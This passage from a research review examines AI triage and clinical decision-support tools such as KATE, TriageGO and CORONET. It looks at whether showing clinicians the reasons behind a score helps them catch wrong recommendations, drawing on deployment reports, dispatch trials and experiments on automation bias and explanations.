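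Those 19,652 reviewed records were visits on which KATE's predictions during development had disagreed with the nurse. The experts kept the nurse's level in 40.5% of them and changed it in the rest, though not always to KATE's. The finished model was more accurate, partly because of these corrections, but a nurse who gets an alert still has good reason to check it before changing the level.

### KATE in working departments

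Most accounts of KATE in use come from hospitals that bought it, and none includes a control group. Inspira Health, which runs four hospitals in New Jersey, introduced the tool in mid-2024. Its undertriage rate for high-risk patients then fell from 51.1% to 39.9%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*, a sponsored article based on a discussion that Mednition co-hosted.

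A fall of 11 points would be a much larger effect than TriageGO's, but it is hard to interpret. Inspira created two new nursing roles alongside the software, one to manage the movement of patients and one to care for the sickest. It also gives managers a performance dashboard for each nurse, which could change how nurses assign levels whether or not they read the reasons. The article doesn't define undertriage. If the hospital counted a patient as undertriaged whenever the nurse's level was less urgent than KATE's, part of the improvement would just be nurses agreeing with KATE more often.

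Another of Inspira's figures may be more relevant to missed findings. KATE now produces a prediction for more than 90% of emergency records, up from 80%, and the hospital credits better documentation by nurses. If so, the tool may be improving how nurses collect and record findings in the first place. A nurse who knows that software will check the record has a reason to count the patient's breaths and enter the number, and may well notice something while doing it, though that would not be credited to the highlights.

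UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, which introduced KATE in February 2023, reports two cases in which nurses responded differently to the tool's advice. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that on the first day the tool flagged a triage level that resembled a mistake from an earlier safety investigation, and the nurse corrected it at once. In the other case, reported by TechTarget, a nurse did not follow the tool's advice, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The nurse concluded that KATE must have been detecting something different.

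These stories understandably persuaded staff, but they would be more useful to a buyer if the hospital had also counted the alerts that nurses were right to ignore. UMass Memorial also says it has had fewer triage-related safety reports and fewer patients leaving before being seen, but it was running other improvement projects at the same time. An internal review found that KATE could have flagged sepsis patients an hour earlier than the usual process, but a nurse would still have had to notice the flag and act on it.

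Departments that use KATE could fairly easily count how often it catches findings nurses have missed, because the nurse enters an acuity level before any notification appears. Neither hospital's account includes such a count.

### An alert that changed little

A capable model can fail to improve decisions even when its alert is hard to miss. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses, and the rest were paramedics. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen in a random half of calls and hid the alert in the other half.

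The final analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognize the arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds earlier on average. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognize the arrest even with the alert on the screen.

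The alerts had less room to improve detection than the software's accuracy might suggest. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. But an alert can help only when the software detects an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise miss, and in the group without alerts, dispatchers missed 32 of the 336 arrests that the software had found. Similarly, a second check at triage can help only when the nurse is wrong and the model is right. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. A rough calculation from its figures gives a plausible range from 2 percentage points worse to 7 better.

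Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no explanation. If the screen had shown that the caller said "making a snoring noise", which can be a sign of cardiac arrest, the dispatcher could have asked about the patient's breathing. That might have helped with some of the 22 missed arrests, but the trial didn't test alerts with reasons, so it can't show whether they would have made a difference.

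A newer trial had a better result without showing the user reasons upfront. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions when two Swedish dispatch centers had more low-priority patients waiting than ambulances to send. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, and the dispatcher could click for more information. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, then sent the ambulance.

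Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later gave the highest NEWS2 score. Dispatchers made the correct choice 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. The researchers acknowledge that this result is fragile, because they ended the trial early and the difference's statistical significance can change with the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs.

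The effect on dispatchers' choices was much clearer. They picked the same patient as the model 54.0% of the time when they couldn't see its choice and 80.9% of the time when they could.

Several differences might explain why the Swedish dispatchers responded so much more than the Danish ones. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice, they already knew that they had to choose, and following the advice took no extra resources because the ambulance was going to somebody anyway. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation and was usually wrong, and following it meant sending an ambulance and a physician. A triage alert that appears when the nurse saves the level falls between these two cases, because the nurse is already making a decision but moving a patient to level 2 may use up the last free bed.

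The Swedish trial is relevant to highlights mainly because it shows how much a recommendation alone can change decisions. If a mark beside a patient's name can change that many, TriageGO's 4.3-point gain quite possibly came from its recommended level alone, and not from the sentence underneath.

### What the reviews found

Recent reviews have found much more evidence about models than about nurses using them. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) included 27 studies published by the end of 2025. In the four that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, the models scored an average of 0.874 out of 1 for ranking patients by risk. The reviewers caution that a high score is not proof that patients do better.

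They also estimated that, under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. In the worked example for TriageGO, the reduction in missed patients comes to about 13 per 10,000, near the bottom of that range, though the departments also gave fewer patients an urgent level. One deployment is not enough to show whether the projection overestimates the catches or the false alarms.

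Hong and colleagues also describe the effect of these tools on clinical outcomes in actual use as poorly defined. They found that clinicians preferred plain-language summaries to technical charts, which is useful to a designer but doesn't show that the summaries help nurses catch findings they had missed. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 review, criticizes the field for small tests and a lack of validation across several hospitals.

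Larger comparisons exist, but they test whole systems. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, compared Infermedica, an AI-supported system, with the ESI and the Manchester triage scale in 18,000 patients at one Istanbul hospital. Even if the AI system clearly did better in such a study, the result would not show which part of the system had helped.

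No study has compared triage nurses who see a recommended level with highlights and triage nurses who see the same level without them. The closest is a simulated trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, but it included no triage nurses, and its results on showing findings without a recommendation were inconclusive.

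## What clinicians do when the score is wrong

In experiments, clinicians often followed wrong scores, and showing them the reasons behind the scores did little to stop this. Several of these experiments compared the score alone with the score plus reasons, so they can show what effect the reasons had, which the triage deployments could not. None of those comparisons involved triage nurses, and the closest used nursing students and a few nurses.

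### Nursing students and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They acted as nurses monitoring patients remotely. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10.

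The screen always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results, and in one study condition it showed only these. The other conditions added a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, or both. Like highlights at a triage desk, the annotations pointed to particular findings. The researchers chose some cases on which the algorithm performed well and some on which it performed badly.

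*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the most accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 53 to 67% compared with no AI, while the most misleading predictions made it 96 to 120% worse. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change either result.

These percentages are based on participants' concern about patients, not correct answers. Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who were not. The researchers expressed each change in concern as a share of how well participants had told the two groups apart without AI, so a fall can exceed 100%.

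Suppose that participants without AI give emergency patients an average concern of 7 and other patients an average of 4. The gap is 3 points, so a change of 3 points counts as 100%. With those invented averages, the published percentages would have this effect on an emergency patient:

| Prediction on the screen | Change in performance | Concern about the emergency patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7 |
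| Most accurate | 53 to 67% better | 8.6 to 9.0 |
| Most misleading | 96 to 120% worse | 4.1 to 3.4 |

If participants did 100% worse, they would be no more worried about a patient having an emergency than about one who is fine. Beyond 100%, they would be less worried about the patient having the emergency. AI Frontiers describes this kind of reversal in routine cases. When the AI's predictions were misleading, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, although they had handled the same cases easily without AI.

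The model's weaknesses cancelled the participants' strengths, so the two did not cover for each other as a buyer might hope. Bad predictions also hurt participants' performance more than good ones helped. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, roughly two in three would have to be good for participants to break even. This estimate is crude because most predictions fall somewhere in between, and because it treats a missed emergency as no worse than a false alarm. The experiment also can't show how often a hospital would get such bad predictions, since the researchers picked the cases to test the software hard.

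### What the annotations did

Annotations without a prediction also helped when the algorithm was right and did harm when it was wrong, but both effects were smaller. This fits the earlier point that choosing what to highlight is a form of advice. Removing the score from a triage screen might therefore make the tool's mistakes less dangerous, but probably also make the tool less useful.

Once a prediction was on the screen, the annotations hardly mattered. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, had "roundly overwhelmed" any effect they had. Participants mostly followed the bar even when the accompanying data did not support it, and their performance fell sharply. The equivalent at triage would be a screen that recommends level 3 for the 28-year-old with a possible ectopic pregnancy while highlighting her pulse of 120 and blood pressure of 92/50, which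 ought to make a nurse doubt the level.

Perhaps the annotations would have had more influence if the prediction had been less prominent than a solid red bar, which is hard to ignore. A designer could reasonably try that, but any triage tool that recommends a level has to display it somewhere, and the nurse will look for it.

The study's reliance on students is the main reason for caution in applying its results to triage. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether practising nurses behave differently. Participants also had only the data on the screen. A triage nurse can see that a patient is gray and sweating, which might be enough to override a reassuring score, but may also have a line of people waiting and less time to question it.

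### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

An earlier experiment found much the same with working clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a vignette study with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, lab results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, clinicians judged separately whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD was a cause.

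Each clinician saw two patients without AI, then six with it. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six and, for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation for each prediction, with colors laid over the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

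Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

In 100 assessments, clinicians would get about 73 right on their own, 62 with the biased model and 64 with the biased model and its explanations. The benefit of the explanations was 2.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better. At the top of that interval, explanations would have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased model, so the result doesn't prove they are useless. But even then, clinicians would have done better without the AI.

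In one explanation, reproduced in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the colored areas of the X-ray are on the bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, a disease of the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

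The biased predictions mostly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. The nearest equivalent at triage is overtriage, so the experiment provides less evidence about the more dangerous mistake, where a wrong score reassures a nurse about a sick patient. Morey's experiment provides some of that evidence because its misleading predictions erred in both directions. Its annotations were also on ordinary clinical data, which answers the objection that colored X-rays are an odd form of explanation.

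Explanations may add little even when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

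### How strongly a wrong recommendation pulls

Other experiments show how large a problem reasons would have to overcome. In Kücking, Busch and colleagues' *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (2026), 223 physicians and nurses made 1,338 decisions about maceration (skin softened and damaged by moisture) in photographs of wounds, which they saw with AI recommendations.

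In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026), a correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 10, which would take a clinician from being right half the time to 91% of the time. Incorrect recommendations significantly reduced accuracy. The correctness of the advice mattered far more than work experience, which had an odds ratio of 1.89.

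This study is useful evidence because many participants were nurses or physicians doing a task they might do at work. But it measures how much a recommendation influenced them, not whether giving reasons would have weakened that influence. An expert panel decided the correct answers, because no simple test can show whether a wound is macerated. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025), a companion paper, adds that the researchers deliberately left out time pressure.

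The effect can be much larger. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a mammography experiment in which clinicians were correct about 80% of the time when the software's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced clinicians, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced.

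One experiment did concern triage, but in a simulated pandemic. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) had people triage patients with a software agent that gave advice and extra information about the patients. The advice was sound in one condition and biased in the other. The results suggested that participants did not have enough control to correct the bias, but the researchers called the study exploratory.

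The experiment also can't show whether giving reasons helps. According to *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, the agents gave no explanations. Participants also had to make decisions when treatment was scarce, which raises moral questions that a nurse choosing between levels 2 and 3 usually doesn't face. Some of the same researchers studied pandemic triage again in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025). Participants reported a lower moral load when the agent triaged on its own. A nurse might feel some of the same relief in leaving a hard decision to a score, although the study didn't test that.

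### Faster agreement, slower disagreement

Showing the reasons for a score can also affect how long clinicians spend on a decision. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19 (*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 2023). A tool called CORONET gave each patient a severity score from 0 to 3 and recommended discharge for scores below 1.

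For the first five patients, participants saw only the recommendation and the score on a colored bar. For the other five, they also saw a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes, and a SHAP bar chart of the findings behind this patient's score. The median times per patient were:

| | Score alone | Score with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
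| Participant disagreed | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Agreeing with the score took 10 seconds less when clinicians saw reasons. Practice could explain this, because the reasons always came with the last five patients. But practice should have made disagreeing faster too, and it took 23 seconds longer. That increase could be due to chance, so this isn't conclusive. The pattern still makes sense, because clinicians seem to have little left to check when the reasons match what they already think, but have to work out who is wrong when the reasons conflict with it.

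Wysocki and colleagues see a danger of confirmation bias, where people notice the findings that support their view and pass over the rest, but they also think the extra time may help people think harder before they override the tool or defer to it. At triage, the danger seems greater than the benefit. If the nurse and the model both wrongly choose level 3, a plausible list of reasons could lead the nurse to end the assessment sooner, and nothing else on the screen would prompt the nurse to look again.

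In each of the two sets of five patients, CORONET wrongly recommended discharge for one. The tool assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is, and these two patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice when they saw the score alone, compared with 11 when they also saw the reasons for it.

The apparent improvement is a difference of four people, and the two groups of decisions concerned different patients. The second patient may have been easier to recognize as an emergency, although the researchers tried to make the cases equally difficult. Participants also completed the study online and unsupervised, and nine spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients. Even if the reasons helped, nearly half the participants still sent home someone who should have stayed.

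### Why the reasons help so little

A triage nurse has to choose an acuity level. An AI score supplies one, while a list of findings leaves the nurse to work one out. *Do as AI say* (2021) suggests that nurses may accept the score even when it is wrong. In its experiments, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from software or from a person. The suggested diagnosis may have served as an anchor, a starting point from which people do not move far enough, and led the physicians to look for findings that fit it.

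Highlights could make that search easier. When a nurse sees "level 2" for the 34-year-old with abdominal pain and looks for evidence to support that score, a heart rate of 102 is already listed.

Follow-up analyses in Morey's experiment suggested that participants did not reliably recognize when predictions were right or wrong. According to AI Frontiers, the results did not come from a lack of effort or a conscious choice to leave the decision to the software. The predictions seemed to change how participants thought about the patients. If so, telling nurses to stay alert is unlikely to be enough.

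In other settings, people may stop looking for information themselves. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) describes operators who rely on the software's output instead, especially when it comes as fluent text. A nurse who does this might never ask the question that would have exposed the error.

Both problems add to the case for having the nurse enter a level before seeing the score. In the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and Wysocki and colleagues, clinicians had access to the model's answer while they were still forming their own. In Mastrianni and colleagues' trauma experiment, clinicians who had answered first mostly kept their answers, which protected them from most of the wrong recommendations.

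Checking also takes time. Tajima notes that systematic reviews identify task complexity, mental workload and the effort of verification as the main influences on overreliance. A nurse can recount a patient's breaths in a minute or less, but can't quickly check on the screen whether a rate of 24 justifies level 2 in a woman with COPD. When there is a line at the desk, accepting the level will often be easiest.

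Some clinicians also don't know what the reasons imply. In the biased-model experiment, nearly 67% of participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Someone who has never heard of such bias may see colored bones on an X-ray and assume the software has found something a human would miss.

That assumption has some basis, because finding patterns that people overlook is one reason to use these models. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes the same difficulty. Several participants said that the findings behind the AI's suggestions did not seem physiologically plausible. An odd reason could mean that the model is wrong or that the clinician has something to learn, and the clinician can't tell which from the list alone.

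Clinicians who can read the chart may still not understand the tool's errors. In the CORONET study, 18 of 23 participants found the SHAP chart easy to interpret. But for 13 of the 23, the reasons did not change how well they understood when and why the tool gave wrong recommendations, and for 17% they made that understanding worse.

CORONET's most serious error was hard to detect from its chart. The tool did not account for emergencies caused by cancer treatment, so a participant looking at the chart had to notice what was missing from it. A short statement of what the model leaves out, such as "does not consider cancer treatment", might do more to prevent this kind of error than a more accurate bar chart.

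The score's dominance is probably the most widely applicable of these explanations. Unfamiliar charts may explain some of the results with X-rays and SHAP, but annotations on familiar data, such as heart rate, still did not protect nursing students from a misleading prediction.

### Would better reasons or better training help?

One reply is that these experiments tested poor explanations on people who had no training in using them. Discussing their own study, Jabbour and colleagues suggest that images may be a bad way to describe what a model is doing, that text might work better, and that clinicians may need more practice with explanations.

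For triage, *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) recommends a short list of the main reasons for escalation, an indication of uncertainty, and a prompt that requires clinicians to consider an override in high-risk borderline cases. It also recommends giving consistent reasons for near-identical patients. These suggestions are sensible, and following them would avoid several faults of the experimental displays, but they do not show that nurses would reject more wrong scores.

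Favorable studies of explanations need careful reading for the same reason. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so the result can't show whether explanations made people more discerning or just more trusting. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) found that advice influenced healthcare workers more when it came with an explanation. Greater influence, like a higher weight of advice, doesn't show that their decisions improved.

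The evidence for changing the form of the advice is better. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), participants decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased algorithm told them what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of advice appeared as a descriptive flag, with no instruction about whom to send, their decisions stayed unbiased.

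This agrees with the weaker effect of annotations alone in Morey's experiment, and it supports using the word "consider" rather than a flat instruction. But a flag may protect people from bad advice just by influencing them less. A triage tool that nurses easily ignore would do little harm when it was wrong, but it would also miss most of its chances to help.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, members of the public decided how urgently someone needed care. They often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. But those who used ChatGPT made no better decisions than people without it, while those who used a good symptom-assessment app did improve. The ChatGPT users seem to have had trouble recognizing correct advice, and ignoring wrong advice helps much less when that happens.

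Expertise seems to help clinicians tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Tajima reports that, in the wound research, clinicians with certified wound-care training and those who were better at the diagnosis agreed less often with incorrect recommendations. Kücking (2024) found that non-specialists, who had the most to gain from the software, were also the most prone to automation bias, and recommended specialized training. In the mammography experiment, when the software was wrong, very experienced clinicians were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.

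They were still wrong more than half the time. AI Frontiers warns that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The findings may be compatible if recovery depends on skill at the particular judgment rather than time in the job. A nurse with 20 years on the wards might be new to triage, and would then be less equipped to question a confident score than a younger colleague who assigns acuity levels every day.

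These comparisons are between people who already differed, so they can't show how much a training course would change anyone. Clinicians who seek out a wound-care certificate may have been more careful to begin with. If a department trains its nurses, practice on cases where the tool is known to fail seems more promising than a lesson on reading SHAP charts, because most participants in the CORONET study could read the chart and many followed the wrong advice anyway.

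## What clinicians do when the highlights are irrelevant or misleading

A nurse who sees a bad reason beside a score may overlook it, reject a correct score because of it, or find it convincing and accept a wrong score. Some evidence supports each possibility. Intensive care physicians gave about as much weight to advice with randomly generated reasons as to advice with none, and doctors and students reading X-rays accepted more wrong advice when it came with a written explanation. No triage nurses took part in these studies, though one set of interviews included seven intensive care nurses.

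A nurse who distrusts a score because its reasons are poor would be wrong about the woman with the infected cat bite, but right about the 28-year-old who may be bleeding internally. An experiment that reports only how often clinicians followed the advice can't show whether they noticed the reasons.

### Reasons generated at random

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of meaningless explanations in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. They gave 32 physicians at a Vienna hospital the paper charts of 59 critically ill ward patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI system's estimate, and then estimated again. The physician also chose between intensive care and palliative care, assuming that the pandemic had made resources scarce. Most physicians took about three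 minutes per patient.

The researchers said that two independent AI systems were available, but both gave the same estimate for any patient. The only difference was that one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly mattered most. Some of those factors were real and others fictional, and the researchers had generated all the values at random.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians' first estimates were about 16 percentage points from the advice on average, so a difference of 0.04 would change the final estimate by less than one point. In 30% of cases, the physicians kept their first estimate, and in the rest they typically moved halfway to the advice.

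The physicians did rate their trust in the two systems differently. When the researchers asked them in February 2023, at least seven months after the sessions, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with the chart and 4 to the one without.

Physicians therefore remembered trusting the software much more when it showed the random chart, but the chart did not increase the software's influence on them. A hospital that chose between two triage displays by asking nurses which they trusted could easily pick one whose reasons were worthless. Physicians who reported more trust in the software overall also tended to follow it more (a correlation of 0.56), so the ratings helped to show which physicians followed the advice, but not which display made them follow it. The long delay may also have affected the ratings, because physicians who only vaguely remembered the two systems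 might have assumed that the one with reasons was better.

Some physicians questioned the factors in the chart, and Laxar and colleagues suggest that this made them more skeptical of the advice. If the chart put off some physicians and reassured others, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average, so the similar weights don't prove that everyone ignored the chart. The experiment also had no version with genuine reasons, and it measured movement toward the advice rather than accuracy.

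Unlike nurses doing triage on arrival, the physicians were rationing intensive care, deciding from charts who would get a chance of recovery. They may have examined the factors more carefully than a nurse choosing between levels 2 and 3 would. The nurse can also look at the patient and change the level later. The warning about trust ratings probably applies to triage too, but the particular weights may not.

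### Whether anyone looks at the reasons

A nurse has to read a bad highlight to be misled or warned by it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml when the screen also listed five findings behind the suggestion. Doctors took 79 seconds per patient with the suggestion alone and 83 seconds with the findings. The extra four seconds could easily be due to chance, and even if the difference was real, it is little time to consider five findings.

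The same team later used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 physicians looked in a mock intensive care room (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). Each physician assessed six simulated patients and chose doses, then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen with four kinds of explanation. For two of the six patients, the AI recommended dangerously high or low doses.

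Physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on each explanation about 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones, but the experiment was too small to confirm that difference. Physicians who rated an explanation more useful had not looked at it more, which is another reason to be careful with ratings.

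In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), the 38 physicians in the simulation said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Those with eye-tracking data didn't look back at the patient's monitor or chart any more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They seem to have recognized most of the bad doses from their own knowledge, without investigating why the AI had suggested them. Errors would be harder to recognize at triage, because the researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme, while a wrong acuity level is often off by only one.

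The simulation has a serious limitation as a test of explanations. For each patient, the physicians saw the same explanations whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so the explanations couldn't help them tell which it was. The results suggest that physicians don't turn to the explanations when advice looks wrong, but they can't show whether a more informative explanation would have helped.

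Eye tracking is still useful because, as *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* points out, whether users accept advice doesn't show whether they went back to the original evidence. At triage, a nurse who keeps level 3 may have checked the highlighted pulse and found it normal, or may have closed the window without reading it.

### Rejecting a sound score

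Poor reasons can lead clinicians to reject correct advice. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read 80 chest X-rays each. The study sought participants trained in chest X-rays who were not specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the suggestions came without an explanation, and the rest came with a colored map of the areas that had influenced the model, a written explanation, or both.

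Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, so the researchers could separate good and bad explanations of right and wrong advice, the same four combinations as in the earlier table of triage screens. Participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than with no explanation when a poor map accompanied right advice or a good map accompanied wrong advice.

When the AI's advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a map. This was partly because text made them more willing to agree with the AI in general. They accepted 67.3% of its suggestions when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Greater agreement helps when the advice is right but leads to more errors when it is wrong.

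Clinicians may be more tolerant of odd reasons for an alert. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 clinicians from Australian intensive care units, half of them nurses, about a tool that predicts deterioration alerts up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two lists of three factors, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor in the first list matched the vital sign that had set off the alert, while nothing in the second list did. For the other, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

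The conflict didn't trouble the clinicians much, as long as the predictions were accurate. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. But the same doctor said that information that seems out of context "is sufficient to make me less certain." Twelve of the 14 clinicians said in some form that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking.

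The clinicians were giving opinions in interviews, and every alert they discussed was correct, so the interviews can't show whether the same tolerance would lead them to accept a wrong alert. A poor reason is also easier to tolerate when acting on the alert means only checking the patient again, rather than assigning a scarce bed.

Some doctors in the sepsis experiment thought the listed findings were implausible, possibly because the software ranked findings by how closely the patient resembled the average of a group of similar patients. Such a list can show what makes a patient typical rather than what makes them ill. Yet the doctors changed their doses about as much with the list as without it, so the objections didn't noticeably reduce the suggestion's average influence.

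### Accepting a wrong score

The written explanations in the X-ray experiment did the most harm when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a relatively correct written explanation than when it came with no explanation.

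An explanation can be factually correct even when the advice is wrong, because the features it describes may be real but not enough to justify the diagnosis. For example, the 34-year-old with abdominal pain had a heart rate of 102, which did not justify level 2.

Text and a map together worked better than either alone when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people could combine the text and the map to work out whether the AI was right.

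Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide. They liked text alone best and maps alone least, and they judged the AI with maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

The *Nature Medicine* experiment on skin images found a similar effect of written explanations, but mainly in people with no medical training. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

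| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with a colored map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It would therefore raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. A test that reported only the average would make these explanations look successful, but at triage it could hide a serious problem, because an explanation that persuades a nurse to underrate a patient's urgency is more dangerous than one that persuades the nurse to overrate it.

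The language model's explanations rarely included made-up signs of disease. More often, they cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves.

### How far experience protects

The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each image. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall. It makes the sensible argument that an expert can test an explanation against what they know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

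The results are weaker than that description suggests. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, while the lay people, who had an easier task, started at about 70%. The physicians could therefore have followed many wrong predictions without their measured accuracy falling much.

A comparison with 320 medical students avoids part of this problem because the students did the same task as the physicians. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they got answers right only when the AI was right. But each person saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong, so someone who didn't recognize those diseases would count as deferential even if they had ignored the AI.

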